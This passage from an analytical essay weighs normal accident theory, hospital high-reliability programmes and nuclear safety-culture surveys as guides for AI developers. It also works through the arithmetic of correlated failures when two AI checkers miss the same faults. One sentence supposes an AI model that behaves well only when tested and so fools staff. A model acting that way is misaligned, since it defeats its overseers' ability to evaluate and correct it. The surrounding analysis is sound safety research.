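| Methods | All the agents depend on the same few tools | An agent can usually find another way to do a task |
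| Slack | The agents use all the computing power the company has paid for | The company can quickly rent more |
| Buffers | The only safeguards are those that engineers thought to build | Old versions of the code happen to survive, so staff can go back to them |
| Substitutes | Every replacement has the same flaws | Any agent can take over from any other |

Both analysts could be right about all the facts. One calls the system tightly coupled mostly because of the agents' speed and similarity, and the other calls it loosely coupled mostly because the staff can pause, replace and undo.

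The analysts might differ partly because they draw the boundary of the system in different places. Staff can reverse almost any mistake in the company's own code, but if the system also includes the company's customers, an agent may send a payment that nobody can get back. The analysts may also disagree about whether to count what staff could do or what they are likely to do. For example, staff may be able to pause an agent, but that helps little if nobody notices the problem until morning.

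People who classify AI systems may mean different things by coupling. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) uses "strong coupling" for agents so close and similar that they trust one another's harmful actions and spread the damage. Perrow would treat the agents' shared model as a sign of complexity rather than coupling.

Experts have disagreed in the same way about systems that people had run for decades. Researchers on high-reliability organizations regarded air traffic control and aircraft carriers as complex, tightly coupled systems that nevertheless had very few accidents. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reply that both are loosely coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake, and a carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its aircraft.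 If Dulac and colleagues are right, these organizations support Perrow's theory instead of counting against it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly points out that applying Perrow's theory to a particular AI deployment requires an account of the relevant interactions. Knowing whether the 500 agents' changes take effect at once or wait an hour for approval would be more useful than settling on a label. Adding the wait would loosen the coupling whichever analyst is right, provided the approver actually reads the changes.

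### What could count against the theory

If the 500 agents run for ten years without a serious accident, a defender of normal accident theory can still say that the accident hasn't happened yet. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* (Silvast and Kelman, 2013) gives this as one of two reasons why evidence doesn't seem able to refute the theory. The other is that an analyst can draw the system's boundaries so that a normal accident did or did not take place.

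Perrow's definition of a normal accident also makes his theory hard to test. He counts an accident as normal only if everyone was trying very hard to be safe, but investigators usually find that somebody neglected something, so few accidents qualify. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), Perrow recalls that in 1984 he anticipated a major nuclear power disaster within a decade. Chernobyl followed two years later, and Bianchi and colleagues write that it unfolded very much as he had outlined. Yet Perrow blamed both Chernobyl and the 2011 Fukushima disaster on management failures, so neither was a normal accident by his definition. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objects that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents and that its concepts are ill-defined.

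Regulators also need to know how soon to expect an accident, and the theory calls accidents inevitable without supplying a rate. If a system has the same chance of an accident every year, however small, an accident becomes almost certain over a long enough time. But the chance of an accident within 40 years is 98.5% if the yearly chance is one in ten, and 0.004% if it is one in a million. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) reports a similar objection from Shrivastava and colleagues, who call inevitability "immaterial for practical purposes" because the wait may be far longer than the system's working life.

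A defender of the theory can give up its forecast but still rank systems by complexity and coupling. Complex and tightly coupled systems should then have more system accidents than simpler or looser ones, which researchers can at least try to test. The ranking also suggests simplifying such systems or decoupling their parts, and abandoning them if neither is possible and an accident could kill hundreds of people. Silvast and Kelman would keep teaching the theory because, they argue, even if the theory is a truism, society keeps building technology as if it were false. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) applies the same idea to AI by recommending traditional risk management for harms with a linear cause and methods that analyse the whole system, such as Leveson's, for the rest.

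The advice to simplify and decouple a system is easier to accept than the advice to abandon it. Dulac and colleagues argue that Perrow was too pessimistic because he considered only one safety measure, redundancy (adding backups), and that simpler, more loosely coupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals. Perrow accepted that almost all systems that began as complex and tightly coupled had later become less so. The jet engine, for example, is simpler in this sense than the piston engine. Abandonment needs a stronger argument, because a system can rank as more dangerous than others and still be safe enough to keep. Whether to abandon it depends on how much harm an accident could do, what people would lose without the system, and whether a redesign could work.

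Researchers have rarely tested even the ranking. Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, studied 70 American oil refineries over five years and found a statistically significant link between accidental releases of hazardous substances and the resources available to a refinery, which he associated with coupling. According to Sammarco (2005), in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, Wolf's research also found more releases, fires and explosions at refineries with high complexity and tight coupling. These findings support the ranking, but the complexity index was based partly on the number of processing units, pipes and junctions, and a refinery with more pipes has more places to leak even if nothing interacts unexpectedly. In an experiment by Sammarco, 32 people operated a simulated lighting system and found it less predictable and harder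 to use when it was more complex. This supports Perrow's point about confused operators, but the experiment didn't measure accidents.

For his 1993 book *The limits of safety*, the political scientist Scott Sagan searched formerly classified archives on American nuclear weapons for near misses. The weapons' safety record seemed excellent, but he found a hidden history of close calls. His cases included the Cuban missile crisis and the 1968 crash of a nuclear-armed bomber near Thule, in Greenland. He judged that normal accident theory explained his findings better than high-reliability theory did. The study is good evidence that a clean record can hide danger, but weaker evidence that disaster was inevitable, because none of the close calls ended in a nuclear explosion and safeguards may be part of the reason. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* cites nuclear weapons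 as a complex, tightly coupled system with a very low accident rate.

### When two checks miss the same faults

*Limits of safety* (1995), a conference summary of Sagan's research, also warns that adding redundant safety devices to a complex organization often creates hidden common-mode failures. This matters because of arithmetic that holds whether or not the rest of the theory is true.

Suppose a company checks its software twice, and each check misses 1 fault in 100. If the misses are independent, 1 fault in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01) gets past both checks.

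Now suppose that a tenth of each check's misses have a shared cause. Perhaps two AI models do the checking, and neither learned to recognize a certain kind of fault because they had the same training data. Both checks then miss 1 fault in 1,000 for that reason alone. Each also misses 9 in 1,000 for reasons of its own, and those misses coincide by chance 0.009 × 0.009 of the time. The total is

0.001 + 0.009² = 0.001081

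or about 11 in 10,000. Each check is exactly as good as before, but about eleven times as many faults get past both. A third check with the same weakness would barely help, because the 10 faults in 10,000 with the shared cause would get past it too.

The tenth is an invented figure, but a company could estimate the real one. It could plant 10,000 known faults, of which one check should miss about 100, and see how the other check does on those 100. If the checks are independent, the other check will miss about one of them. With the shared cause in the example, it will miss about 11. The planted faults would have to resemble real ones, which may be difficult to arrange for new kinds of AI failure. (Aircraft designers also have to estimate how often backups fail together, though the sociologist John Downer credits aviation's reliability mainly to long experience with similar designs.)

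This is a good reason to examine whether safeguards are independent before relying on them together, and it supports Maas's advice to use varied designs. The second check is still worth keeping, since a single check would miss 100 faults in 10,000. A backup makes things worse only if it causes new failures or encourages people to take more risks. Dulac and colleagues give the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as a safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

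The calculation gives the share of faults that get past both checks, but not how many faults there are, how many of them do harm, or how far the harm spreads. It therefore does not forecast a catastrophe, and it would apply equally to two smoke alarms on one fuse in an ordinary house.

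## Hospitals that adopted high-reliability principles

High-reliability theory is easier to test than normal accident theory, because an organization can adopt the recommended habits and see whether it has fewer accidents. Hospitals borrowed the principles of high-reliability organizations (HROs) from aviation, nuclear power and the navy, as people now urge AI developers to do. Their experience is therefore the closest existing test of whether the principles transfer.

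Hospitals had little research to go on when they began adopting high-reliability principles. In 2008 the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) published an influential guide for hospital leaders. According to its summary, the guide offered the experience of other hospital leaders, not the views of researchers.

### What a programme consists of

The five principles describe an attitude more than a set of tasks, so hospitals had to turn them into a programme. Managers take courses on encouraging safe behaviour. Staff learn basic techniques for preventing errors, and some become peer coaches who help colleagues use them. Teams hold short meetings about current risks, called safety huddles. After a patient is seriously harmed, staff investigate the underlying causes in a root cause analysis and record it in an electronic tracking system. Hospitals also publicize "good catches",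 where somebody spotted a problem in time.

Some of these activities correspond closely to the principles. Huddles keep staff up to date on the whole operation, and staff who share good catches are treating near misses as warnings. But the programmes also included surgical checklists and other measures that a hospital could adopt without knowing about HROs. If harm falls after such a programme, those measures may be the reason.

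### Falls of 55% to 100%

The VA Evidence Synthesis Program's 2019 review found seven studies of what happened after hospitals adopted high-reliability principles. Most of the studies were in children's hospitals. The four most comprehensive programmes measured serious safety events, in which a departure from best practice directly causes serious harm to a patient. Three of the four started with about one such event per 10,000 days of patient care.

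All four reported large reductions in serious safety events. Nationwide Children's Hospital reported an 83% reduction and a group of eight children's hospitals in Ohio reported a 55% reduction, both after two years. Cincinnati Children's Hospital reported a 67% reduction after four years, and Genesis Health System reported no serious safety events after nine years.

The reviewers wrote that safety seemed to improve more the longer a programme had run. The four figures don't show this very clearly, since harm fell more at Nationwide after two years than at Cincinnati after four. Even a clear pattern wouldn't prove much, because harm would also keep falling if hospitals were getting safer for other reasons.

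The reviewers rated the overall strength of the evidence as low, partly because the studies lacked concurrent control groups and only one study covered each programme. Few studies checked whether staff kept up the practices, and the reviewers wanted to know more about the effect on workloads.

People cite two sets of figures for this review. The 2019 report covered 20 articles, seven of which measured outcomes, and a later journal version covered 23, nine of which did. Some articles belong to two of the reviewers' three groups (frameworks, measuring tools and outcomes), so the groups add up to more than the totals. The two additional outcome studies also lacked a concurrent control group, so they did not change the conclusion.

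The four successes are not independent either. All four programmes used the same consulting firm, Healthcare Performance Improvement. The Nationwide and Cincinnati studies' lead authors also co-wrote the Ohio study, and the Ohio group probably includes both of their hospitals. A hospital whose programme achieved nothing also has less reason to write about it.

### How harm could fall without the principles

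Hospitals were changing in many other ways during these years. Several were probably introducing electronic medical records, which make it easier to find a patient's details and can include checklists. One of the studies acknowledged that electronic records and better treatment of particular diseases might explain some of its results.

Chance can also produce a large fall in serious events if hospitals start programmes after a bad year. In an invented example, 100 equally safe hospitals average five serious events a year each. If the events are independent, about 13 hospitals will have eight or more in any given year, averaging about nine. If those 13 then start a programme that has no effect, they will average five events the next year, a fall of 44%.

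Regression to the mean, the return of a rate to its usual level after unusually bad years, could explain a lasting fall, but it can't explain a rate that keeps falling year after year, as some of these did. Many of the studies also described their hospitals as high performers, so a run of very bad years is probably not why they adopted the principles. However, weaker hospitals might not get the same results.

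Changes in reporting are harder to assess. Someone has to decide whether each injury resulted from a departure from best practice, and a programme that changes how staff investigate injuries may change those decisions. If staff become more willing to report mistakes, the true fall in harm could be larger than the reported one. But Genesis aimed for zero serious events, and two of the other programmes aimed for reductions of 75% to 80%. Such targets give people a reason, perhaps an unconscious one, to conclude that staff followed best practice when an injury occurred.

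Nationwide also increased its quality-improvement staff from 8 in 2007 to 33 in 2012, and its budget for this work from $690,000 to $3.3 million. Twenty-five extra people working on infections and medication errors would probably reduce harm with or without the high-reliability principles. One could reasonably count the new staff as part of the programme, but then the result is little evidence about the principles themselves. The distinction matters to any company deciding what to copy, because hiring people costs far more than adopting principles on paper.

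The Cincinnati results also raise doubts about how the programmes work. HRO principles are meant to reduce harm by changing how people think and talk about safety, for example by making a nurse more willing to correct a surgeon. In staff surveys at Cincinnati, organizational learning and feedback about errors improved, but teamwork within units and punitive responses to mistakes did not change, and openness of communication got worse. Serious events still fell by two-thirds. The surveys may have missed the important changes, or something other than the principles may have made the hospital safer.

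### What happened when there was something to compare

The Department of Veterans Affairs was about to introduce HRO principles throughout its hospitals. The VA reviewers suggested that starting at some sites would allow a better test, because those sites could be compared with the ones still waiting.

The department started with 18 sites in 2019, and the others followed in 2020 and 2021. *Implementation of a High-Reliability Organization Framework in a Large Integrated Health Care* (Sawyer, Thiyarajan and colleagues, 2024) compared the first 18 with the other 121. Staff at the first 18 reported more safety events and close calls, and their answers about some aspects of safety culture improved more than answers elsewhere.

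Serious safety events, however, did not differ significantly between the two groups. Morales, Hilton and colleagues (2026) report this result in *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff*, a review of eleven studies. They also note that less-serious harm rose slightly at the first 18 sites while falling at the others. They think better reporting probably explains the rise, and they may well be right. But changes in reporting could also make harm appear to fall, so the earlier successes are open to the same doubt.

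A study without a comparison can mislead in either direction. In the survey, teamwork scores rose by 4.87 points at the first 18 sites and by 4.41 at the other sites, a difference of 0.46. Anyone who studied only the first 18 might have credited the programme with the whole rise. Scores for "just culture", which concerns fair treatment of people who make mistakes, rose by only 0.32 at the first 18 sites but fell by 0.60 elsewhere, so looking at the 18 alone would have understated the difference.

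This comparison also has faults. The other sites started their own programmes a year or two later, so the study mostly compares an early start with a late one and may understate the programme's effect. But the department chose the first sites because they seemed most ready, which could make the programme look better than it is. Serious events are also rare enough that a real improvement might not show up. The study found no sign of a reduction close to 55%, though the programme may still have prevented some serious harm.

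The department had already run a pilot at its Truman hospital in Missouri from 2016 to 2018, with daily ward visits by managers, training in simulated emergencies and an annual culture survey. *A High-Reliability Organization Framework for Health Care* (2022) describes the results. Staff reported many more low-harm events, but the rate of serious safety events did not change relative to all VA hospitals. Death and complication rates, adjusted for differences between patients, improved relative to the other hospitals.

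The improvement in mortality is some of the best evidence for these programmes, because it's much harder to reclassify a death than a safety event. But the improvement was at only one hospital, and it began immediately, which is surprising if the programme works by gradually changing a culture.

Morales and colleagues conclude that HRO principles have a positive effect on patient safety. They did not assess the quality of the eleven studies, which is normal for this kind of review, and only a few measured serious harm. They also write in their discussion that serious safety events fell in the Truman pilot, although their table lists no change.

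The evidence on serious harm is mixed. A study of 32 children's hospitals, with no control group, found that serious safety events fell by 32% over three years. The Truman and 18-site studies used other hospitals for comparison and found no effect on such events. Morales and colleagues argue that following the same hospitals over time gives a clearer picture than comparing different ones. That method avoids confusing a programme's effect with differences between hospitals, but it can't separate the effect from everything else that changed over the same years.

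Randall, Slovensky and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions*, tested whether children's hospitals with more of the recommended practices had lower levels of serious harm. In the 25 hospitals they analysed, overall high-reliability scores showed no significant link with harm. The odds ratio was 0.91 (1 would mean no difference), with a 95% confidence interval of 0.78 to 1.05, so a modest benefit is still possible. Hospitals that scored higher on one component, safety culture, did have lower levels of serious harm (odds ratio 0.63). That could be a chance finding, since Randall and colleagues tested several scores, or safer hospitals may find it easier to maintain a good culture.

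A newer study, *Exploring the impact of high reliability organization implementation on patient handling injury* (Morales, Hilton and colleagues, 2025), examined injuries that staff at 124 VA facilities suffered while lifting or moving patients. It compared each facility's injury rate in 2024 with how long its HRO programme had been running and with its "HRO climate", calculated from survey answers by 175,810 staff. Neither was significantly linked to injuries, whether or not the analysis adjusted for staffing levels and the type, size and complexity of the facility.

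By this time all 124 facilities had a programme, so the study couldn't compare facilities with and without one. The differences in climate were also tiny, with facilities that started in 2019 averaging 3.83 on a five-point scale and later ones averaging 3.75. The programmes were mainly meant to protect patients, and a hospital that handles medication perfectly can still have nurses who hurt their backs. The result is a reason not to assume that an HRO programme improves every kind of safety, but it is weak evidence about whether the programmes protect patients.

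Fricke, Galligan and colleagues (2025) reviewed the evidence again for AHRQ in *Examining the impact of implementing high-reliability organization principles on patient safety outcomes*. According to Morales and colleagues, only two studies were good enough or relevant enough to include, which is a very small number after more than fifteen years of hospital programmes.

### A defence of the principles

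Timothy Vogus, a management professor at Vanderbilt University who studied under the founders of the field, thinks many programmes have tested the wrong thing. The interview *In Conversation with Timothy Vogus about High Reliability Organization (HRO) Principles* (Vogus, Lee and Mossburg, 2025) discusses hospitals that combine existing tools, such as huddles and ward rounds, and expect high reliability to follow. Vogus doubts that it will, because the tools weren't designed to change how people think and talk. At one organization that took this approach, staff thought "commitment to resilience" meant that they personally should cope better with being overwhelmed.

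If he is right, results from such programmes are weak evidence for or against the principles themselves. A defender who discounts the VA's disappointing results for this reason must also discount Nationwide's 83%.

Vogus also argues that consistent evidence links high-reliability practices with fewer medication errors and patient falls. One study he co-wrote, a survey of 1,685 nurses, linked a related set of practices for hiring, training and organizing work with fewer of both. These are correlations, so more money or more experienced nurses could explain both the practices and the lower rates of errors and falls.

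His most interesting example is a children's intensive care unit. A new leader who knew the high-reliability principles introduced ward rounds with staff from several professions, and insisted that doctors defer to respiratory therapists on anything to do with breathing. The unit became highly reliable. After the leader left, the staff went back to their old ways and the unit again performed poorly.

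This is better evidence than a single improvement, because a general trend towards safer care would not have reversed when one person left. But we still can't tell whether the principles or the leader made the difference, since the leader may have been good at many other things. Vogus concludes that an organization that depends on one person isn't really highly reliable, and that the habits have to become part of everyday routines. To check that a hospital has adopted more than new vocabulary, he would look for problems that staff catch early, survey answers about what teams actually do, and long periods without harm.

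He acknowledges that nobody knew how the organizations in the founding studies had become reliable, and that there is still no tested set of steps for making an unreliable one reliable, which he calls "a fundamental failing in the literature". He wants hospitals to allow randomized trials. The VA reviewers considered such trials impractical because the programmes are so complicated, but a health system that can't start everywhere at once could at least choose at random which hospitals go first.

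### From patients to AI models

Even a well-designed hospital trial would leave it unclear whether the results apply to AI, because hospitals have far more failures to count. A large hospital might provide 200,000 days of patient care a year. At Cincinnati's starting rate of 0.9 serious events per 10,000 days, it would have about 18 events a year, and managers could hope to notice within a few years if the number halved. Less serious errors are much more common, so staff learn about them sooner. An AI developer worried about a catastrophe that has never happened can't measure its progress this way, and a fall in smaller failures need not make a catastrophe less likely.

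Hospitals also know much more than AI developers about what staff should be doing. The definition of a serious safety event assumes a best practice existed, and much of the training in these programmes helps staff reliably follow practices already known to be right. That could work well for the parts of AI development that have settled procedures, such as controlling who can access a model's code. It would help less where nobody yet knows the right procedure, such as when deciding whether a new model is hiding what it can do.

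Vogus finds that hospitals tend to be good at recovering once something has gone wrong, as when a trauma team passes leadership to whoever knows most about the problem, but weaker at anticipating trouble. In his surveys, staff tend to give their hospital its lowest score on reluctance to simplify, partly because doctors learn to rule things out and have to work quickly. An AI developer might get no chance to recover from a catastrophic failure, so it would depend most on the anticipatory habits that hospitals have found hardest to adopt.

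The Ohio programme's approach to sharing safety data may be easier to borrow than its other parts. The eight hospitals agreed not to compete on patient safety, and a state law passed in 2010 gave them legal protection so that they could share safety data without fear of undue liability. AI developers that wanted to exchange reports of near misses would also worry about lawsuits, and they compete more fiercely than children's hospitals do. The Ohio results can't show how much harm the sharing prevented, but the programme shows that organizations in the same business can agree to share safety data and that a legislature can help.

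## Safety culture surveys as predictors of accidents

Randall and colleagues found that serious harm was less common in children's hospitals with better safety culture scores. If such scores predict accidents in general, a regulator could require AI developers to survey their staff and treat a low score as a warning. The warning would be useful even if a poor culture doesn't itself cause accidents. A company that spends money on improving its culture, however, is assuming that a better culture prevents them.

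### From individual answers to a score

A safety climate survey asks employees how far they agree with statements about their workplace. Min, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Association between the safety climate and occupational injury in the Korean working population*, put five statements to 5,512 Korean workers. Two of them were that management encourages employees to follow safety rules even when the schedule is tight, and that employees help each other to work safely. Agreement with these counted as a good sign, but agreement with another statement, that minor accidents are a normal part of daily work, counted as a bad one. The researchers classed the climate as unfavourable if a worker gave two or more bad answers, and about a third of workers did.

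Researchers usually score an organization by averaging its members' answers. *An updated analysis of safety climate and downstream outcomes* (Geczik, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a study of US fire departments, used seven questions about senior management and seven about immediate supervisors. The researchers averaged each department's answers and converted the averages to a 100-point scale, which firefighters would find easier to interpret.

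### How closely scores and injuries are linked

Researchers usually express the link between safety climate and accidents as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. A negative correlation means that groups with a better climate tend to have fewer accidents. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined earlier studies and found that a group's shared safety climate was more strongly associated with accidents and injuries than any other factor it examined, including personality. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) did a similar analysis. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance in U.S. nuclear power operations* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) gives the average correlations for organizations as −0.39 across six studies in Christian's analysis and −0.24 across 11 in Beus's.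 Both figures are corrected for measurement error, so the correlations in ordinary survey data would be weaker.

Suppose a regulator ranks 100 companies by survey score and by number of accidents. If the two were unrelated, about 6 of the 25 companies with the lowest scores would also be among the 25 with the most accidents. If both measures follow a bell curve, that number would rise to about 9 with a correlation of −0.24 and about 11 with −0.39. Using the survey would be better than guessing, but most of the low-scoring companies would not be among those with the most accidents.

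The choice of questions also affects the correlation. Some questionnaires include questions about how dangerous the job is. Offshore drillers may say their work is very dangerous and may have many injuries, however careful their employer is. Beus and colleagues found that such irrelevant questions inflated the link between climate and injuries. The most reliable predictor was whether employees thought management was committed to safety. They also found that the link weakened when researchers counted injuries over a longer period, which makes the surveys less promising for predicting rare events.

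### Why the correlations may mislead

Accidents can lower survey scores, because an employee who sees a colleague get hurt may think less of the company's safety rules. Many studies compared a survey with injuries that had already happened. When Beus and colleagues separated these from studies that counted later injuries, they found that past injuries predicted an organization's safety climate better than its safety climate predicted future injuries. Clarke's earlier analysis found the opposite, with correlations of −0.22 for past injuries and −0.33 for later ones, but it mixed individuals' opinions with group averages.

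Doing the survey before counting accidents doesn't completely solve this problem. At a dangerous plant, last year's accident could lower this year's score, and the same hazard could cause another accident next year. A regulator would need to know how much the score adds to a forecast based on the plant's accident record, which a simple correlation doesn't show. Studies that followed workplaces over time have had mixed results. Morrow and colleagues describe a five-year study in which safe behaviour predicted the next year's accident rate but safety climate did not. In another study, climate predicted minor injuries at a manufacturing company over five months.

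A correlation can also arise because the same people supplied both sets of answers, a problem called shared-method bias. Among the Korean workers, 2.0% of those who reported an unfavourable climate had an accident or injury in the previous year, compared with about 1.1% of the others. After adjusting for other differences, Min and colleagues estimated that the odds of injury were 2.2 times higher in an unfavourable climate. But someone who resents the company may be more likely both to criticize its managers and to remember an injury. *Enhancing hospital safety* (Aghaei, Askaripoor and colleagues, 2025), a study of 343 Iranian hospital employees, has the same problem because its data on safety climate and on accidents in the past year both came from questionnaires. The researchers found a correlation of only −0.18 between the two, yet they concluded that a better climate reduces accidents.

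Averaging answers across a department reduces this bias, because one person's mood matters much less. In Geczik and colleagues' 2017–18 survey, each extra point on management's commitment to safety was associated with about 2% lower odds that a firefighter reported an injury. These injuries, too, happened in the year before the survey.

Under-reporting can hide a real link between survey scores and accidents. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that employees fail to report up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses, for reasons such as fear of discipline or of losing a bonus. If a well-run plant records 9 of its 10 injuries and a badly run plant records 6 of its 20, the badly run plant looks safer. Something similar may have happened in Korea, where employees of companies with labour unions reported a better safety climate but also more injuries. Union members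 may feel freer to report injuries, or unions may be more common in dangerous industries.

### The survey of US nuclear plants

Morrow and colleagues avoided some of these problems by comparing employees' answers with records kept by other people. In the summer of 2010, they invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each of 63 nuclear sites (97% of US sites) to take a survey. They got 2,876 usable responses, an average of 46 per site. The final survey had 60 statements on nine topics, such as training and willingness to raise concerns. Respondents rated statements like "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" on a seven-point scale.

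The researchers compared each site's average survey score with eleven measures of its performance in 2010 and again in 2011. Some measures came from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates the plants, and others from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. The table shows how each measure correlated with the overall survey score, with asterisks marking statistically significant results.

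| Measure | Same year (2010) | Next year (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Safety allegations that plant staff made to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings that the NRC linked to safety culture | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Those findings that concerned human performance | −0.28* | −0.12 |
| Those findings that concerned identifying and fixing problems | −0.37* | −0.27* |
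| Recurring problems that worried the NRC | −0.23 | −0.26* |
| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Power production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Accidents to workers | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Six of the eleven correlations were significant in 2010 and seven in 2011, but only emergency shutdowns, findings about fixing problems, and chemical impurities had a significant correlation in both years. If survey scores were unrelated to performance, chance would make about one of the 22 correlations significant, so some of the links are probably real. With only 63 sites, though, each figure is imprecise. The correlation of −0.27 between survey scores and the next year's shutdowns is consistent with a true value anywhere from −0.02 to −0.49.

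Morrow and colleagues concluded that the survey scores were more strongly and consistently linked to measures from the same year than to measures from a year later. The overall scores don't show this clearly, but an analysis using all nine topic scores together supports it. They explained 23% to 52% of the variation in most of the 2010 measures. For 2011, they explained 48% of the variation in allegations and 27% in chemical impurities, but 20% or less in most of the other measures. With this many sites, nine sets of random numbers would explain about 15% on average, so most of the forecasts were little better than chance.

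None of the eleven measures counts nuclear accidents. Emergency shutdowns and chemical impurities are probably the best evidence, because they depend least on anyone's opinion. Allegations are complaints from staff, so unsurprisingly there were more of them at sites where staff gave more negative survey answers. Several other measures rely on inspectors' judgments, and inspectors and staff may just have noticed the same problems.

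The published statistics also imply that only about 6% of the variation in individual answers was between sites, and the rest was between people at the same site. Averaging the answers of 46 people per site still gave a fairly stable score, with about 73% of the variation in site averages due to real differences between sites. With ten respondents per site, that share would have been about 37%, so a survey of a small team is much less reliable.

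Morrow and colleagues acknowledge that one survey can't establish cause and effect. They didn't measure any safety culture before and after it improved, so their study can't show that safety performance improves when safety culture does. Miller, Hammond and colleagues (2019) nevertheless cite it as evidence for that claim.

### Texas City and the wrong measure of safety

The survey scores had no significant link with accidents to workers, the outcome most of the other studies measured. This may not be a serious weakness, because the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery suggests that such accidents aren't a good guide to the risk of a disaster.

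On 23 March 2005, workers at a BP refinery were restarting a unit when a tower overfilled with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack, and the vapour exploded, killing workers in temporary trailers nearby. The refinery had been reporting low injury rates. In 2007, an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reported that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign that it was controlling the risk of fires, explosions and toxic leaks at its US refineries.

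Injury rates mostly reflect common accidents such as falls and strains. Handrails and better gloves can reduce these accidents, but they don't stop a tower from overfilling. A faulty level gauge may hurt nobody for years and then contribute to a disaster. A correlation between safety climate and injuries is therefore weak evidence about explosions, and even weaker evidence about a catastrophe caused by AI.

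BP might have learned more from asking workers about the risk of a catastrophe than from its injury rate. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's investigation, consultants who surveyed and interviewed workers at BP's Texas City refinery shortly before the explosion found widespread fear of a catastrophe. That fear was a good reason to inspect the equipment, but one case can't show how often such fears are justified, since workers at other refineries may have been just as afraid and had no explosion.

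### What a survey could find at an AI developer

A survey could tell an AI developer whether its staff are afraid to speak up, whether they think managers ignore their reports, and whether they feel pressure to skip tests before a release. Kroll and colleagues describe organizational cultures of "no bad news" as a precondition for disaster that is widespread in information technology. Senior managers may be the last to learn that they have such a culture, and an anonymous survey is a cheap way to find out. Even a safety regulator can have this problem. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017), reported that surveys of the NRC's own staff had found an unacceptably high share who feared reprisals. (The group campaigns on nuclear safety, but the surveys were of the agency's employees.)

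A safety culture survey can't detect a danger that nobody at the company has noticed. If an AI model behaves well only when it is being tested, and the staff believe the tests, they may honestly rate the company's safety highly. Nuclear workers have this problem less, because they can compare what they see with long-established procedures.

Company averages can also hide a problem in a small team. Suppose 980 of an AI developer's 1,000 employees rate its safety culture 5.6 out of 7 on average, and the 20 who test its models for dangerous abilities rate it 2. The company average is still above 5.5. The developer should therefore look at results for each team, although answers are harder to keep anonymous in a small one.

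Comparisons between companies are even harder to interpret. One employee may take "safety" to mean preventing rude answers, while another takes it to mean preventing a loss of human control. Some people join an AI developer because they are worried about the technology, and they may judge a careful employer more harshly than less worried people judge a careless one. If a survey asked whether the company's models could cause a disaster, the answers would mostly reflect opinions about the technology rather than about the employer.

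Researchers also could not easily check whether the scores predict anything. They would need about 85 companies to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.3, and far fewer companies than that train the most capable models. They could instead compare teams within companies, using incidents such as failed containment of a model during a test, but this would not show whether the scores predict catastrophes.

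### When a regulator reads the scores

The NRC has deliberately avoided using employee surveys to monitor plants. In 2002, investigators blamed a weak safety culture for serious damage to a reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Two years later, the NRC's commissioners told their staff to pay more attention to safety culture, but to rely on inspectors' observations rather than surveys. *Results of the Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review* (McKenna, 2023) describes how this approach worked over roughly the next 15 years.

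When inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) find a fault at a nuclear plant, they can tag it with the aspect of safety culture that contributed most to it. Among plants under ordinary oversight, 42% of those with 14 or more tags for human performance in a year were under closer oversight the next year, compared with 18% of the others. The tags therefore had some predictive value, but most of the plants with many tags were not under closer oversight the next year. The NRC also supplied both the tags and the judgments that led to closer oversight.

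An indicator can also easily change for reasons unrelated to safety, as happened at the NRC. From 2015 to 2020 the number of minor inspection findings fell by almost 75%, mainly because the NRC changed how inspectors decided which faults to count. The NRC also raised the number of tags needed to trigger a formal warning about human performance or problem-solving, and no plant reached the new threshold. Someone who looked only at the warnings might have thought that the plants had solved their cultural problems.

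Employees' answers would be easier to influence than inspection findings. If a low score could delay a release, managers might run the survey just after good news, or remind staff of the consequences of a bad result. Employees who own shares in the company would also have a reason to give high scores. Morrow and colleagues mention no penalty for low scores in the nuclear survey, so even the modest correlations they found might not last if a regulator introduced one. They also note that nobody has established what score counts as healthy. Even without pressure to score well, a better score may not mean safer work. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship*, which surveyed manufacturing employees twice, a year apart, warns that changes in scores don't necessarily match changes in behaviour.

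### Asking for practices instead

A regulator can avoid some of these problems by requiring specific practices. Protected reporting, for example, gives employees a channel for raising concerns and forbids the company to punish them for using it. Inspectors can check whether the channel exists, trace how the company handled a sample of reports, and investigate if someone loses their job after complaining. The EU code's request for a "healthy risk culture" gives inspectors much less to check, although some of the code's examples of such a culture are specific practices like this.

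McKenna notes that in US nuclear regulation, protection for people who raise concerns is the only part of safety culture tied to a legal requirement, a ban on discriminating against them. In one case, the NRC asked a company to look into a possible problem in its radiation protection department. The company found that employees there were reluctant to speak up, and it fixed the problem before the department's performance declined. We can't tell whether this prevented an accident, but the NRC had a specific complaint to pursue and could check later whether employees had become willing to talk.

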